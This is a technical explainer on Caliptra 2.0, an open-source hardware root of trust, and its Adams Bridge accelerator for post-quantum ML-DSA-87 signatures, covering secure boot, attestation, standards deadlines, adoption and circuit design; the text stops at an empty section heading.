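# Caliptra 2.0 and the Adams Bridge accelerator: post-quantum signatures in an open-source root of trust

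## What is Caliptra, and why does it need post-quantum signatures?

Caliptra is an open-source design for a hardware root of trust, the small part of a chip that every later security check depends on and that nothing else checks. Chip makers build it into larger data-center chips, where it secures start-up and lets the chip prove its identity to a remote computer. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry body that publishes open data-center designs, released the first draft specification in October 2022. That December, Caliptra joined CHIPS Alliance, the Linux Foundation project that hosts its code (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Caliptra's second generation, specified in July 2025, adds digital signatures meant to withstand attack by quantum computers.

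Caliptra's founders complained that the security properties of existing roots of trust varied from one product to the next. Server makers covered the gaps with extra security chips on the motherboard. The founders wanted to fix this with a shared design that anyone can read, for use in every large chip in a server. The project's readme, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, lists CPUs, GPUs, DPUs (processors that handle networking and storage) and TPUs (Google's AI processors) as targets. Mark Russinovich and Bryan Kelly, who announced the project for Microsoft, also named accelerators. The chips that train and run AI models were therefore in scope from the start.

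### From power-on to attestation

A server chip of this kind is a system on a chip (SoC), a single piece of silicon holding processors and supporting circuits. When the chip powers on, two small start-up programs run, one for the SoC and one for Caliptra. Both are stored in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. Nearly everything that runs later is firmware, which can be replaced by the maker or by an attacker who gains access to the storage that holds it.

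The SoC's ROM passes Caliptra's ROM the firmware that Caliptra will run. Caliptra's ROM runs it only if it passes the checks described in revision 2.1 of the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a process called secure boot. The firmware image carries public keys for two signers, the chip's vendor and its owner (a cloud company, for example). Anyone could put their own keys in an image, so the ROM computes a hash of the vendor's keys, a short fingerprint that no other input will match in practice, and compares it with a hash in the chip's fuses, which are bits that can change only once. It does the same for the owner's keys if the owner has programmed a hash. The ROM then rejects revoked keys, verifies both signatures, and checks each part of the image against its hash in the signed header. It also refuses any image whose security version number is below the number in the fuses, because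 an old release can be genuine and still have a known vulnerability.

Secure boot protects the chip but gives an outsider no evidence. For that, Caliptra relies on measurement, which means hashing a piece of code and storing the hash before the code runs. Each stage of the SoC's start-up measures the next one and deposits the result in Caliptra. There are 32 registers for the purpose, each 384 bits long. Some hold only the current value. Others are cumulative, and firmware can change them only by extending them:

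new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)

Here ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Nobody knows how to run the hash backwards, so later firmware cannot restore what a register held before. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a chip that updates its firmware without rebooting, from version A to B to C, where B turns out to be malicious. A snapshot taken at the end would show only C, which is harmless. The cumulative register still carries a trace of B, which B could not erase, although it could have tampered with some other stored measurements while it ran.

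The chip now has a record of what it started, and it needs a key to sign the record with. Caliptra gets one through DICE, a standard method of deriving a device's keys from a secret in the chip and the measurements of its firmware. The secret sits in the fuses in scrambled form. Caliptra's hardware unscrambles it at a cold boot, uses it to derive what follows, and wipes it. At each later stage Caliptra mixes the previous stage's secret with a hash of the next piece of code, roughly like this:

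next secret = HMAC(previous secret, hash of next firmware ‖ security state)

HMAC is a hash that takes a key. The security state records conditions such as whether the debug port is open. Caliptra derives a key pair from each secret and uses each private key to sign a certificate for the public key below it.

| Key | What Caliptra derives it from | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID, the factory identity | The device secret | The manufacturer |
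| LDevID, the owner's identity for the device | The device secret, plus random bits that the owner may burn into fuses | The IDevID key |
| First-firmware alias | The LDevID secret, a hash of the first firmware, the security state | The LDevID key |
| Runtime alias | The first firmware's secret, a hash of the runtime firmware | The first-firmware alias key |
| Leaf key | The runtime secret and measurements of other parts of the SoC | The runtime alias key |

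If a single bit of the firmware changes, the chip derives a different secret, and so a different key. Malicious firmware therefore cannot sign as the good firmware it replaced, because it never receives that firmware's secret.

A remote computer requests an attestation, or signed reply, by sending the chip a random number. Caliptra signs the number with the leaf key, and the remote computer receives the signature, the certificate chain and a log of measurements. It checks the chain up to the manufacturer or owner, compares the measurements with those of releases it accepts, and uses the random number to rule out a replayed answer.

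An attestation shows which device answered and which firmware and settings it started with, but not what the device is doing. CHIPS Alliance limits Caliptra to services "useful to power on a system or start a task" and keeps it off the path that working data takes. A GPU's attestation would therefore be the same whether it was training a language model or rendering a film. Matching the firmware to a known release lets the verifier check for that release's known bugs, but doesn't prove that it has no others.

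Version 1.0, which CHIPS Alliance (2025) dates to March 2024, offered identity, measurement and attestation, and left firmware update and recovery to other components. Its scope was deliberately narrow because competing companies could agree on a smaller block more easily.

### What a quantum computer could forge

In version 1.x every signature that the device makes uses ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, on a standard curve called P-384. The private key is a number d. The public key is a point Q on the curve, with

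Q = dG

where G is a fixed point that everyone knows and dG means G added to itself d times. Computing Q from d is quick. Recovering d from Q is the discrete logarithm problem, and for a curve of this size the best known methods on ordinary computers need something like 2^192 steps. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the key, which would bring the problem within reach of a large enough quantum computer. Longer keys are no way out. The US National Security Agency (NSA) rules them out in NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), where it also admits that it does not know when such a machine will exist and that experts disagree significantly about the timing.

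An attacker with that machine would need only public keys, and Caliptra's are easy to get. The fuses hold only a hash of the firmware-signing keys, but every firmware image contains the keys themselves at the front. The attacker could use them to compute the vendor's and the owner's private keys, then sign firmware that would run on any chip relying on those ECDSA keys alone.

Attestation would fail too. A device's certificate contains its IDevID public key, and an attacker who recovers the matching private key can issue a complete set of false certificates beneath it. A compromised server, or a machine with no Caliptra block, could then pass as a healthy one. The design offers some protection against a thief who copies the device secret in the supply chain. The owner burns fresh random bits into the chip on delivery, which gives it a new LDevID key that the thief can't derive. This does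 little against a quantum attacker, because the new public key also appears in a certificate. The manufacturer's certificate key would be even more useful to an attacker, who could use it to certify nonexistent chips.

Most public discussion of the quantum threat concerns encryption. The White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, warns of adversaries "collecting United States information now, and decrypting it later". A message recorded today becomes readable once a capable quantum computer exists, however many years later. Signatures have no hidden content to recover, so a forger must have the quantum computer while somebody still relies on the key. If a verifier checked an attestation in 2026, forging another one in 2040 does not undo that check.

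Hardware needs post-quantum signatures much sooner than software that updates itself over the internet, which can perhaps wait a while. NSA treats firmware signatures as more urgent than other kinds because the algorithm that checks them is often locked in for the life of the system, and it expects that some systems will need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before the rest of their cryptography changes. In Caliptra, the checking code is in ROM and the key hashes are in fuses. The factory identity cannot be renewed, and its certificate expires on 31 December 9999. If a design team freezes a chip in 2026, servers might get it in 2028 and still be running it in the mid-2030s, with whatever signature algorithm the team chose at the start. Morgan Stern (2025) of NSA advised hardware buyers to make sure that new equipment can at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, which probably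 means a quantum-resistant signature in the root of trust from the outset.

### The new standards and their deadlines

Post-quantum cryptography uses algorithms that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published its first three finished standards for it. FIPS 203 specifies ML-KEM, which two parties use to establish a shared encryption key. FIPS 204 specifies ML-DSA, a general-purpose signature algorithm. FIPS 205 specifies SLH-DSA, a signature algorithm built entirely from hash functions. OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, pairs SLH-DSA with ECDSA for secure boot, according to its *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* documentation.

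NSA made a narrower choice for national security systems (the government's military, intelligence and similar networks). Its list, CNSA 2.0, requires the strongest versions of two of the algorithms, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, and does not approve SLH-DSA for any use. The stronger versions have larger keys. An ML-DSA-87 public key takes 2,592 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA on P-384.

From 1 January 2027, all new acquisitions for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 unless NSA notes otherwise. Equipment that cannot support the CNSA 2.0 algorithms must be phased out by the end of 2030, and use of the algorithms becomes mandatory at the end of 2031. Stern (2026) presented the same years in March 2026, and *The 2027 Procurement Gate*, a commentary last corrected in October 2026, still gives 1 January 2027. Exceptions include products that already hold a validation, which remain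 approved until that validation expires. The rule applies only to national security systems, but a company that sells the same server chip to the Pentagon and to other customers has little reason to design two roots of trust.

NIST has proposed a slower retirement for the rest of the federal government. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft report also known as IR 8547, would deprecate the weaker versions of ECDSA and RSA after 2030 and disallow all versions after 2035. P-384 is among the stronger versions, so only the 2035 date applies to it. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* still listed the report as a draft in the summer of 2026. But according to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*, the June executive order requires the government's high-value assets and high-impact systems to move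 to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031, four years before NIST's draft would disallow P-384.

### Why the signatures in version 1.x were not enough

The first generation of Caliptra already supported one post-quantum signature algorithm, LMS (Leighton-Micali Signature), whose security depends only on hash functions. Under revision 1.0 of the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a chip maker can configure the ROM to require an LMS signature on firmware in addition to the ECDSA one. NSA had recommended LMS for firmware because validated versions were on sale before ML-DSA was.

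LMS is built on one-time signatures. In the variant Caliptra uses, the signer picks 51 random secrets and hashes each one 15 times in a row, forming 51 chains whose end points serve as a one-time public key. To sign a message, the signer hashes it and writes the result as 48 digits between 0 and 15, plus 3 checksum digits. For each digit a, the signer releases the value a steps along the corresponding chain. The verifier hashes that value another 15 − a times and checks that the result matches the end point. A forger can hash forward to increase a digit, but the checksum ensures that another digit must then decrease, which would require reversing the hash.

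A firmware vendor needs to sign more than once, so LMS places 2^15 (32,768) of these one-time keys at the leaves of a hash tree and publishes the root. Using a leaf twice is dangerous because the two signatures expose two points on many of the hash chains. An attacker can hash forward from the earlier point on each chain to forge signatures on messages the signer never approved. The signer therefore has to keep a reliable record of every leaf it has used.

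A vendor can keep that record because it signs a modest number of releases inside a dedicated security module that tracks the count. Caliptra 1.x accepts 32 trees from the vendor, enough for about a million signatures, and CHIPS Alliance recommends generating them in modules at different locations. The chip only verifies signatures, which requires no record. McGrew and colleagues, in their description of LMS for internet engineers, say it suits compact verifiers.

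LMS is much harder to use in a device that signs attestations. Caliptra keeps no state through a cold reset and derives its keys afresh from the device secret, so an LMS signer inside it would return to the first leaf at every power-on unless it had a permanent counter. Fuses could provide one, but they are scarce; Caliptra's version counters need to reach only 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects owners to use them sparingly. At one attestation a minute, a tree of 32,768 leaves would also run out in less than 23 days. Taller trees last longer but take longer to build, and even this one needs about 25 million hash computations (32,768 leaves × 51 chains × 15 steps). According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra boots and derives its whole chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz. That is 80 million clock cycles, or about three for each hash in the tree, while a typical hash circuit takes 64 or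 more per hash. In any case, NSA approves LMS only for signing software and firmware.

Caliptra 1.x could verify firmware in a way that would resist quantum attacks, but the device's own certificates and attestations still used ECDSA. Its threat model excluded quantum attacks, with a note that this exclusion would soon be removed, and version 2.0 removed it. ML-DSA requires no record of past signatures, and NSA accepts it for every signing purpose, but the chip must be able to compute signatures with a secret key that never leaves the silicon.

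## What did the 2.x releases add, and who plans to use them?

Caliptra 2.0 can compute post-quantum signatures using a new circuit called Adams Bridge. With version 1.x, chip makers had to supply the controller that fetched firmware, the logic around the fuses, and a way to recover a chip with damaged firmware. The 2.x releases keep the original block as Caliptra Core and add open-source parts from CHIPS Alliance to put around it. Together, these form the Caliptra Subsystem, a complete root of trust.

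### From Core to Subsystem

Chip makers can still take Core alone and connect it to their own security controller. CHIPS Alliance calls this passive mode in its 2.0 specification of July 2025. It works much as version 1.x did. In Subsystem mode, Caliptra controls the start-up of the whole chip and must approve the other processors' firmware.

The biggest addition is the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), a second small processor for code that only the chip's maker can write. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024), the MCU configures pins, controls resets and enforces the maker's security policy, but it has no cryptographic circuits and depends on Core for every hash and signature. Competitors can therefore share the cryptography, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and keep their own start-up code separate. Makers can start from the development kit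 in CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides, which includes emulators, an example MCU ROM written in Rust, and Tock, an operating-system kernel that isolates programs from itself.

The other new parts are a fuse controller, a life-cycle controller that tracks whether the chip is still in manufacture or already in production, an interface to an external bus, and control logic for the MCU. To use the Caliptra trademark, a maker must include Core and all of these parts unchanged, but may add clocks, firewalls and mailboxes. The four founding companies control the trademark and settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote.

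### One boot of a 2.0 Subsystem

Chips commonly read their firmware from a nearby flash memory chip, but a Subsystem can do without one. Another component, typically the small computer that supervises the server (the baseboard management controller, or BMC), sends the firmware over a serial bus called I3C. CHIPS Alliance calls this streaming boot, and built it from commands that OCP had defined for recovering a broken device. At each power-on, Caliptra's ROM reports that the device is in recovery mode, with flashless boot as the reason. A chip that has lost its firmware therefore needs no separate rescue procedure, because the BMC sends a good copy as it does at every power-on.

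CHIPS Alliance specifies roughly this sequence:

1. The MCU's ROM and Caliptra's ROM start. Caliptra's hardware reads the secret fuses itself, and the MCU's ROM copies over the remaining fuse values.
2. Caliptra's ROM tests its cryptographic circuits, including ML-DSA-87, on inputs with known answers. A wrong answer stops the boot. Caliptra then derives the factory and owner identities.
3. The BMC sends Caliptra's firmware in pieces of up to 256 bytes. If the receiving buffer is full, the interface refuses the next piece until Caliptra has made room.
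4. Caliptra's ROM verifies the signatures on this firmware, measures it and runs it.
5. The BMC sends the SoC manifest, a signed list of hashes for the chip's other firmware. Caliptra verifies it with keys from its own firmware image.
6. The BMC sends the MCU's firmware. Caliptra writes it into memory that the MCU cannot yet reach, hashes it and compares the hash with the manifest. If they match, Caliptra sets a "go" bit and the MCU starts.
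7. The MCU fetches firmware for the rest of the chip and passes each image through Caliptra's hash circuit. Caliptra sets a go bit for each image that matches the manifest.

The last step depends partly on the chip maker. Caliptra can signal its approval on a wire, but the maker designs the processors that receive the signal. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the maker build hardware to block execution until the signal arrives. Early in the boot, before Caliptra's firmware is running, the ROM can store only eight measurements from the rest of the chip. If the MCU submits more, attestation has to stay off until the next cold reset.

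In chips made of several smaller dies, the main die can boot as above and then use the same protocol to stream firmware to the others.

Updates on a running chip follow a similar path. The MCU puts the new image in spare memory, and Caliptra hashes it there and checks it against the manifest. If the update is for the MCU, Caliptra then waits for a command to activate the image. The hardware resets the MCU, and Caliptra copies in the new code. The MCU is unavailable only from the reset onwards, so the rest of the chip has to hold its requests during that time.

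### Where ML-DSA-87 comes in

ML-DSA-87 first matters for security at step 4. The header of Caliptra's firmware image has room for two signatures from the vendor and two from the owner. In each pair, one signature is ECDSA and the other is LMS or ML-DSA-87, depending on a fuse setting. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for ECDSA. If both signers use ML-DSA-87, those keys and signatures take about 14 kilobytes in total, compared with 384 bytes for the ECDSA ones. The vendor gets four ML-DSA keys, compared with 32 LMS trees. Four is probably enough, because the vendor needs the spares only if it has to revoke a key.

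ECDSA remains compulsory for firmware, and CHIPS Alliance describes ML-DSA-87 as an option "in addition to ECDSA". When the ROM checks both signatures, a forger has to break both algorithms. If someone found a mathematical flaw in ML-DSA, which is much younger, ECDSA would still protect the firmware against attacks by ordinary computers. However, because LMS is also an option, a chip can conform to the 2.0 specification without using ML-DSA to check its firmware.

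Certificates also use post-quantum signatures, but the specification describes them inconsistently. Its text requires each certificate to have dual signatures, ECDSA and ML-DSA-87, but its tables of certificate fields list only ECDSA and still contain the name "Caliptra 1.0". The tables are probably left over from the first generation, since CHIPS Alliance also left several "FIXME" notes in the document. The rule for serial numbers allows either an ECDSA or an ML-DSA-87 public key, which suggests two parallel certificates at each stage instead of one certificate with two signatures. Either way, Caliptra needs an ML-DSA-87 key pair as well as an ECDSA pair for each identity it derives.

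The manufacturer also needs to certify factory identities with a post-quantum signature. If it uses ECDSA alone, a quantum attacker can forge the top of the certificate chain and bypass everything Caliptra does below it.

Finally, Caliptra signs measurements of what the chip started. The 2025 slides from CHIPS Alliance list post-quantum signing of the measurement registers among the features of 2.0, along with post-quantum support in the service that issues leaf keys for attestation. A remote verifier can therefore request an ML-DSA-87 signature on the measurements, but it has to check that signature to benefit. If it accepts ECDSA alone, it is as exposed to a quantum forger as it was with version 1.x.

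### Secrets, debugging and owners

In version 1.x, the chip maker had to generate each chip's device secret outside the chip and write it into the fuses, so equipment on the production line could leak the secret or give the same one to two chips. A Subsystem can generate the secret with its own random number generator and write it to the fuse controller. In 1.0, an attacker on the production line could also replace the chip's certificate request with their own, and the manufacturer would then certify the attacker's key. Caliptra 2.0 prevents this by authenticating the request with HMAC.

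Engineers investigating a faulty chip need its debug port, which gives access to the processor's internals, but an attacker would want the same access. During manufacture, the chip holds a digest of a secret token in its fuses and opens the port to anyone who has the token. On a chip in production, Caliptra clears its secrets before the port opens, and only a cold boot locks the port again. The chip's certificates record that the port is open, so a remote verifier can check.

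Data-center hardware also changes owners, and the 2.x design lets each owner require its approval for firmware. At a cold boot, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image and keeps it in memory until the next cold boot. An update on the running chip must carry that owner's signature as well as the vendor's. Caliptra also mixes a hash of the owner's keys into the secret from which it derives the first-firmware alias, and records the hash in the alias certificate. If firmware signed by a different owner is loaded, the chip's identity changes and a verifier can see whose key was used. If the hash is also stored in fuses, the chip rejects firmware signed by any other owner.

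Other parts of the chip can use Caliptra's cryptography through a mailbox, a shared buffer for commands and replies. The services include encryption, hashing, random numbers and both kinds of signature. Caliptra keeps the keys in an encrypted area of its own memory and gives the caller only a handle, or reference number. CHIPS Alliance didn't design these commands for speed, so they suit setting up a secure connection, but the chip needs other hardware to encrypt the traffic that follows.

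### What came out, and when

Microsoft announced Adams Bridge at the OCP Global Summit in October 2024. It said that it and the Caliptra consortium were open-sourcing the circuit and integrating it into Caliptra 2.0. Version 2.0 was still a plan then, and CHIPS Alliance had scheduled a design freeze for that month and a second freeze, after verification, for February 2025.

CHIPS Alliance mainly releases register-transfer-level code (RTL), the source from which a chip maker builds the circuit, along with ROM and firmware. The 2025 slides date version 2.0 to April of that year. CHIPS Alliance (2025) dates the first release candidate of the Subsystem's hardware specification to 30 April, and the main 2.0 specification followed in July. In *Caliptra releases*, CHIPS Alliance warns chip makers not to use any 2.0 RTL before 2.0.2, because the ROM requires the later code.

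Version 2.1 came out shortly after the September target in the slides. CHIPS Alliance finished the Subsystem's hardware specification on 12 October 2025, Microsoft presented the release at that year's summit on 14 October, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced the RTL the next day. Version 2.1 contains the second version of Adams Bridge, which computes ML-KEM as well as ML-DSA. The 2024 plan had put ML-KEM, under its older name, Kyber, in Caliptra 2.0, so it arrived one release late. Other changes include a mode in which software hashes a long message before Adams Bridge signs it.

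Version 2.1 also introduced L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management) for self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store. Anyone who obtains a drive's keys can read its contents after it has left the data center, and destroying the keys effectively erases the drive. According to Bryan Kelly's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), Microsoft developed L.O.C.K. with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. It isolates the keys in hardware, arranges them in layers, and supports attested erasure, meaning the drive can give its owner signed evidence of the erasure. At OCP's European summit in April 2026, two Microsoft engineers described another use for the L.O.C.K. mechanism, supplying encryption keys for flash memory (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

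Most of the available information about version 2.2 comes from a list of Caliptra talks that CHIPS Alliance (2026) published in August, ahead of that October's summit in San Jose. Engineers from Microsoft and NXP were to present streaming boot over USB 2.0 as an alternative to I3C. After start-up, the Subsystem can hand control of the USB port to another controller on the chip. A panel with speakers from NVIDIA, AMD, Arm, Microsoft and Oracle was to discuss USB as a common management connection for AI racks, where suppliers currently use a mixture of proprietary links. Google and lowRISC, a non-profit chip developer, were to present wider verification for 2.2, covering parts such as the AES encryption circuit, the I3C interface and the main processor. Their method includes constrained-random testing, in which a program generates many random but valid inputs and records which behaviors they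 have exercised.

The list gives no release date for 2.2, and the latest version on CHIPS Alliance's release page was still 2.1 in May 2026. Microsoft held a Caliptra workshop on 12 October, the summit's opening day, according to eMemory/PUFsecurity (2026), whose chip-security business featured in it. Design & Reuse's *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group* covers the three companies' announcement, three days later, of a group on key storage inside servers. That is a separate design for a security module that holds customers' keys, so the announcement is not a commitment to use Caliptra.

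### Who has said they will use it

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, reported after Caliptra's 2022 launch that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. Its writer also gathered from engineers that both cloud companies would require a Caliptra-based root of trust in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they bought.

By October 2024, CHIPS Alliance had thanked three companies for integrating version 1.x into their products: AMD, ASPEED, which makes server-management chips, and Axiado, which makes security controllers for servers. The July 2025 specification calls Caliptra a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, meaning that it is scheduled to go into future products of these kinds. The specification doesn't name the chips or state which generation of Caliptra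 the companies had committed to.

Outside the founders, Axiado gives the most concrete account. It describes a design that uses Caliptra for identity and attestation, and lists two controllers, the AX3000 and AX2000, as available to buy. Rambus, a supplier of chip designs, announced a companion product in September 2026. According to Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs*, the product runs beside an unmodified Caliptra core and connects the core to the rest of the chip, which overlaps with what the Subsystem does. In *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, written for the analyst firm ABI Research, Menting (2025) calls Marvell and Nuvoton "implied adopters".

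| Company | What was said, and by whom | Date | Product named | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Has integrated Caliptra; later, committed for server chips (CHIPS Alliance) | October 2024, July 2025 | None | 1.x, then unstated |
| Google | Committed for its own cloud chips (CHIPS Alliance) | July 2025 | None | Unstated |
| Microsoft | Committed for its own cloud chips (CHIPS Alliance) | July 2025 | None | Unstated |
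| NVIDIA | Founding member, but has a proprietary root of trust for each chip family (Menting) | December 2025 | None | None |
| ASPEED | Has integrated Caliptra (CHIPS Alliance) | October 2024 | None | 1.x |
| Axiado | Has integrated Caliptra; controllers on sale (Axiado) | October 2024, undated | AX3000, AX2000 | 1.x |
| Samsung, Kioxia, Solidigm | Helped develop L.O.C.K. (Kelly) | October 2025 | None | 2.1 |
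| Marvell, Nuvoton | Implied adopters (Menting) | December 2025 | None | Unstated |
| Rambus | Sells a companion to Caliptra (Design & Reuse) | September 2026 | CryptoManager Root of Trust | Unstated |

In October 2025 Kelly wrote that there had been "broad adoption" of Caliptra since version 1.0, but did not name a product. Less than two months later Menting found that no vendor had announced an individual product line, and expected things to speed up in 2026. Axiado's controllers look like an exception, but a small one compared with the CPUs and GPUs that the founders designed Caliptra for.

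The two statements can both be true, because Google and Microsoft design cloud chips for their own data centers, and such a chip could be in service for years without a public datasheet that lists its root of trust. Menting also suggests that NVIDIA and AMD might stay quiet because they want to keep both the open and the proprietary option available to their cloud customers. Still, outsiders have only the companies' word for "broad adoption". OpenTitan's use is easier to check. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public and named Nuvoton as its manufacturer.

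Activity around Caliptra picked up in 2026. CHIPS Alliance reports that at the April summit, a speaker from the testing company Keysight explained how to prepare for the Caliptra trademark audit, and Marvell presented a scheme for distributing encryption keys from Caliptra to other parts of a chip. In October, Samsung gave a talk on what L.O.C.K. would need to pass FIPS validation, the US government's certification for cryptographic modules. Companies do this kind of work when they expect to ship something, but none of them named a chip that contains a 2.x block. It may be too early for that, since a chip whose design froze just after the 2.1 release might not reach servers until late 2027, several months after the CNSA 2.0 purchasing rule takes effect.

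## How does Adams Bridge compute a signature?

Version 1.0 of Adams Bridge uses only ML-DSA-87 to generate keys, sign and verify. While ECDSA performs a long series of operations on a few 384-bit numbers, ML-DSA-87 works on thousands of 23-bit numbers, so much of the design effort went into supplying the arithmetic units with data.

### The algorithm

ML-DSA works with polynomials that have 256 coefficients each. All arithmetic is modulo q = 8,380,417, so the algorithm keeps only the remainder after division by q. When multiplying polynomials, it replaces x^256 with −1, so the product also has 256 coefficients.

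Key generation starts from a 32-byte seed, which a hash function expands into a public value and some secret ones. The public value generates A, a matrix of polynomials with 8 rows and 7 columns. The secret ones include the source of two vectors, s1 with 7 polynomials and s2 with 8, whose coefficients all lie between −2 and 2. The signer then computes

t = A·s1 + s2

and publishes A and most of t. Without s2, anyone could solve for s1 by ordinary linear algebra. The small errors in s2 defeat that method, and nobody knows an efficient replacement, even for a quantum computer. Saarinen (2025), in *Why “Adams Bridge” Leaks*, puts the cost of attacking ML-DSA-87 at about 2^252 steps on ordinary computers and 2^229 on quantum ones.

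Signing a message takes four steps:

1. **Commit.** The signer picks a random vector y of 7 polynomials, with coefficients up to 524,288 in size, and computes w = A·y. It keeps the top part of each coefficient of w, which has 16 possible values.
2. **Challenge.** The signer hashes the message together with those top parts. The 64-byte result determines a polynomial c with 60 coefficients equal to 1 or −1 and the other 196 equal to 0.
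3. **Respond.** The signer computes z = y + c·s1.
4. **Check.** If the response could reveal something about the secret, the signer discards it and starts again with a new y.

The check is needed because y does not fully hide c·s1. Each coefficient of c·s1 has an absolute value of at most 60 × 2 = 120. If a coefficient of z were 524,388, which is 100 more than y alone can reach, anyone who saw it would know that the matching coefficient of c·s1 was at least 100. Enough such clues would reveal the key. The signer therefore rejects the attempt if any coefficient of z has an absolute value of 524,168 or more. Below that limit, every value is equally likely whatever the secret is, so z reveals nothing about it. A similar check protects s2.

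The verifier knows A, t, c and z, and can use the fact that

A·z − c·t = A·y − c·s2 = w − c·s2

Because c·s2 is small, and the signer has checked that subtracting it changes no top part, the verifier recovers the same top parts that the signer hashed. It hashes them with the message, then checks that the result matches the challenge in the signature and that z is within its limit. A forger who doesn't know s1 would have to find a small z that fits a challenge, and any change to the commitment changes the challenge.

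The public key leaves out the lowest 13 bits of each coefficient of t to save space. The signature therefore includes up to 75 hints, which mark where the missing bits would change a top part.

| | ML-DSA-87, bytes | ECDSA P-384, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 2,592 | 96 |
| Signature | 4,627 | 96 |
| Secret key | 4,896 | 48 |

The signature is 4,627 bytes long. Nearly all of it is z, whose 1,792 coefficients take 20 bits each, or 4,480 bytes. The challenge hash takes 64 bytes and the hints take 83. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, a set of slides by Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut, two of the circuit's designers at Microsoft, lists the signature as 4,595 bytes. That figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the algorithm, with a challenge hash 32 bytes shorter.

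### From the equations to the circuit

Each step has its own hardware, which CHIPS Alliance describes in CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification*.

| Step | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Hash the message and expand seeds | Keccak core |
| Generate A, s1, s2, y and c | Four samplers fed by the Keccak core |
| Multiply polynomials | Number-theoretic transform (NTT) engine and multiplier |
| Take the top parts of w | Decompose unit, which sends them straight back to the Keccak core |
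| Check the response and make the hints | Norm-check and hint units |
| Put the operations in order | Two sequencers |

Adams Bridge uses Keccak, the function inside the SHA-3 family of hashes, to turn a short seed into as many random-looking bits as the algorithm needs. The samplers convert those bits into coefficients in the right range. For A, the sampler reads a 23-bit number and discards it if it is q or more, which happens about once in a thousand tries.

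Adams Bridge never stores the matrix A. Each coefficient goes directly from the Keccak core to the sampler to the multiplier. A has 14,336 coefficients, which at 24 bits each would take 43 kilobytes, and the whole circuit has only 57 kilobytes of memory. The Keccak core produces enough bits for 56 candidate coefficients every 12 clock cycles. The multiplier uses 4 coefficients per cycle, or 48 in the same time, so hashing runs slightly ahead of multiplication. The sampler examines 5 candidates per cycle and puts the spares in a short queue, so a discarded candidate rarely delays the multiplier.

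Memory holds four coefficients at each address, so this arrangement avoids 3,584 writes and as many reads every time the circuit uses A. But the circuit has to generate the whole matrix again in every signing round. It stores the vector y in memory because it needs y to compute both A·y and z.

Multiplying two polynomials directly takes 256 × 256 = 65,536 coefficient multiplications. The NTT, a relative of the Fourier transform that works with remainders modulo q, avoids most of them. It converts each polynomial into a form that lets the circuit multiply the two coefficient by coefficient, in 256 multiplications. An inverse transform converts the product back.

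The transform consists of 8 layers of small operations known as butterflies. A butterfly takes two coefficients a and b and a fixed constant ω, and returns

a + ω·b and a − ω·b

The first layer pairs coefficients 128 places apart, the next pairs those 64 apart, and the last pairs neighbors. Each of the 8 layers takes 128 multiplications, so a transform takes 1,024. Computing A·y takes 7 forward transforms, 56 coefficient-by-coefficient products and 8 inverse transforms. That is about 30,000 multiplications, compared with 3.7 million without the transforms. A needs no transform because ML-DSA treats its sampled coefficients as already transformed.

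The engine has four butterfly units, arranged as two pairs in series, so it completes two layers in each pass through memory. The first pass needs coefficients 0, 64, 128 and 192 together, but the samplers produce coefficients in order and memory stores 0 to 3 at one address. The engine therefore reads addresses 0, 16, 32 and 48, and a small buffer regroups the 16 coefficients into the sets the butterflies need. Each pass takes 78 cycles, and a full transform takes 312.

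Because q = 2^23 − 2^13 + 1, the circuit can reduce a product modulo q by replacing 2^23 with 2^13 − 1, which takes shifts and additions instead of another multiplication.

The two sequencers issue instructions, such as to transform the data at one address and store the result at another. One handles the commitment and challenge, and the other checks the response and writes the signature. CHIPS Alliance says the circuit prepares the next challenge while it checks the current response, in case that response fails.

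Caliptra can store a 32-byte seed instead of the 4,896-byte secret key. The seed stays in the key vault, a store that software cannot read, and a single command regenerates the key and signs with it. When the seed comes from the vault, the circuit also keeps the secret key out of the register where software could otherwise read it. However, *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), a paper on an ML-DSA circuit for aircraft, notes that in the designs it examined this kind of isolation is "stated rather than attacked from the host".

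For ML-KEM-1024, the second version of Adams Bridge reuses the Keccak core and the NTT engine. ML-KEM has a smaller modulus, 3,329, and its transform has only 7 layers, an odd number, while the engine processes two layers at a time. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification*, data therefore passes unchanged through the second pair of butterflies in the last pass. At 600 MHz, generating a key pair takes 11 microseconds, creating a shared key takes 14, and recovering it at the other end takes 20.

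### How long a signature takes

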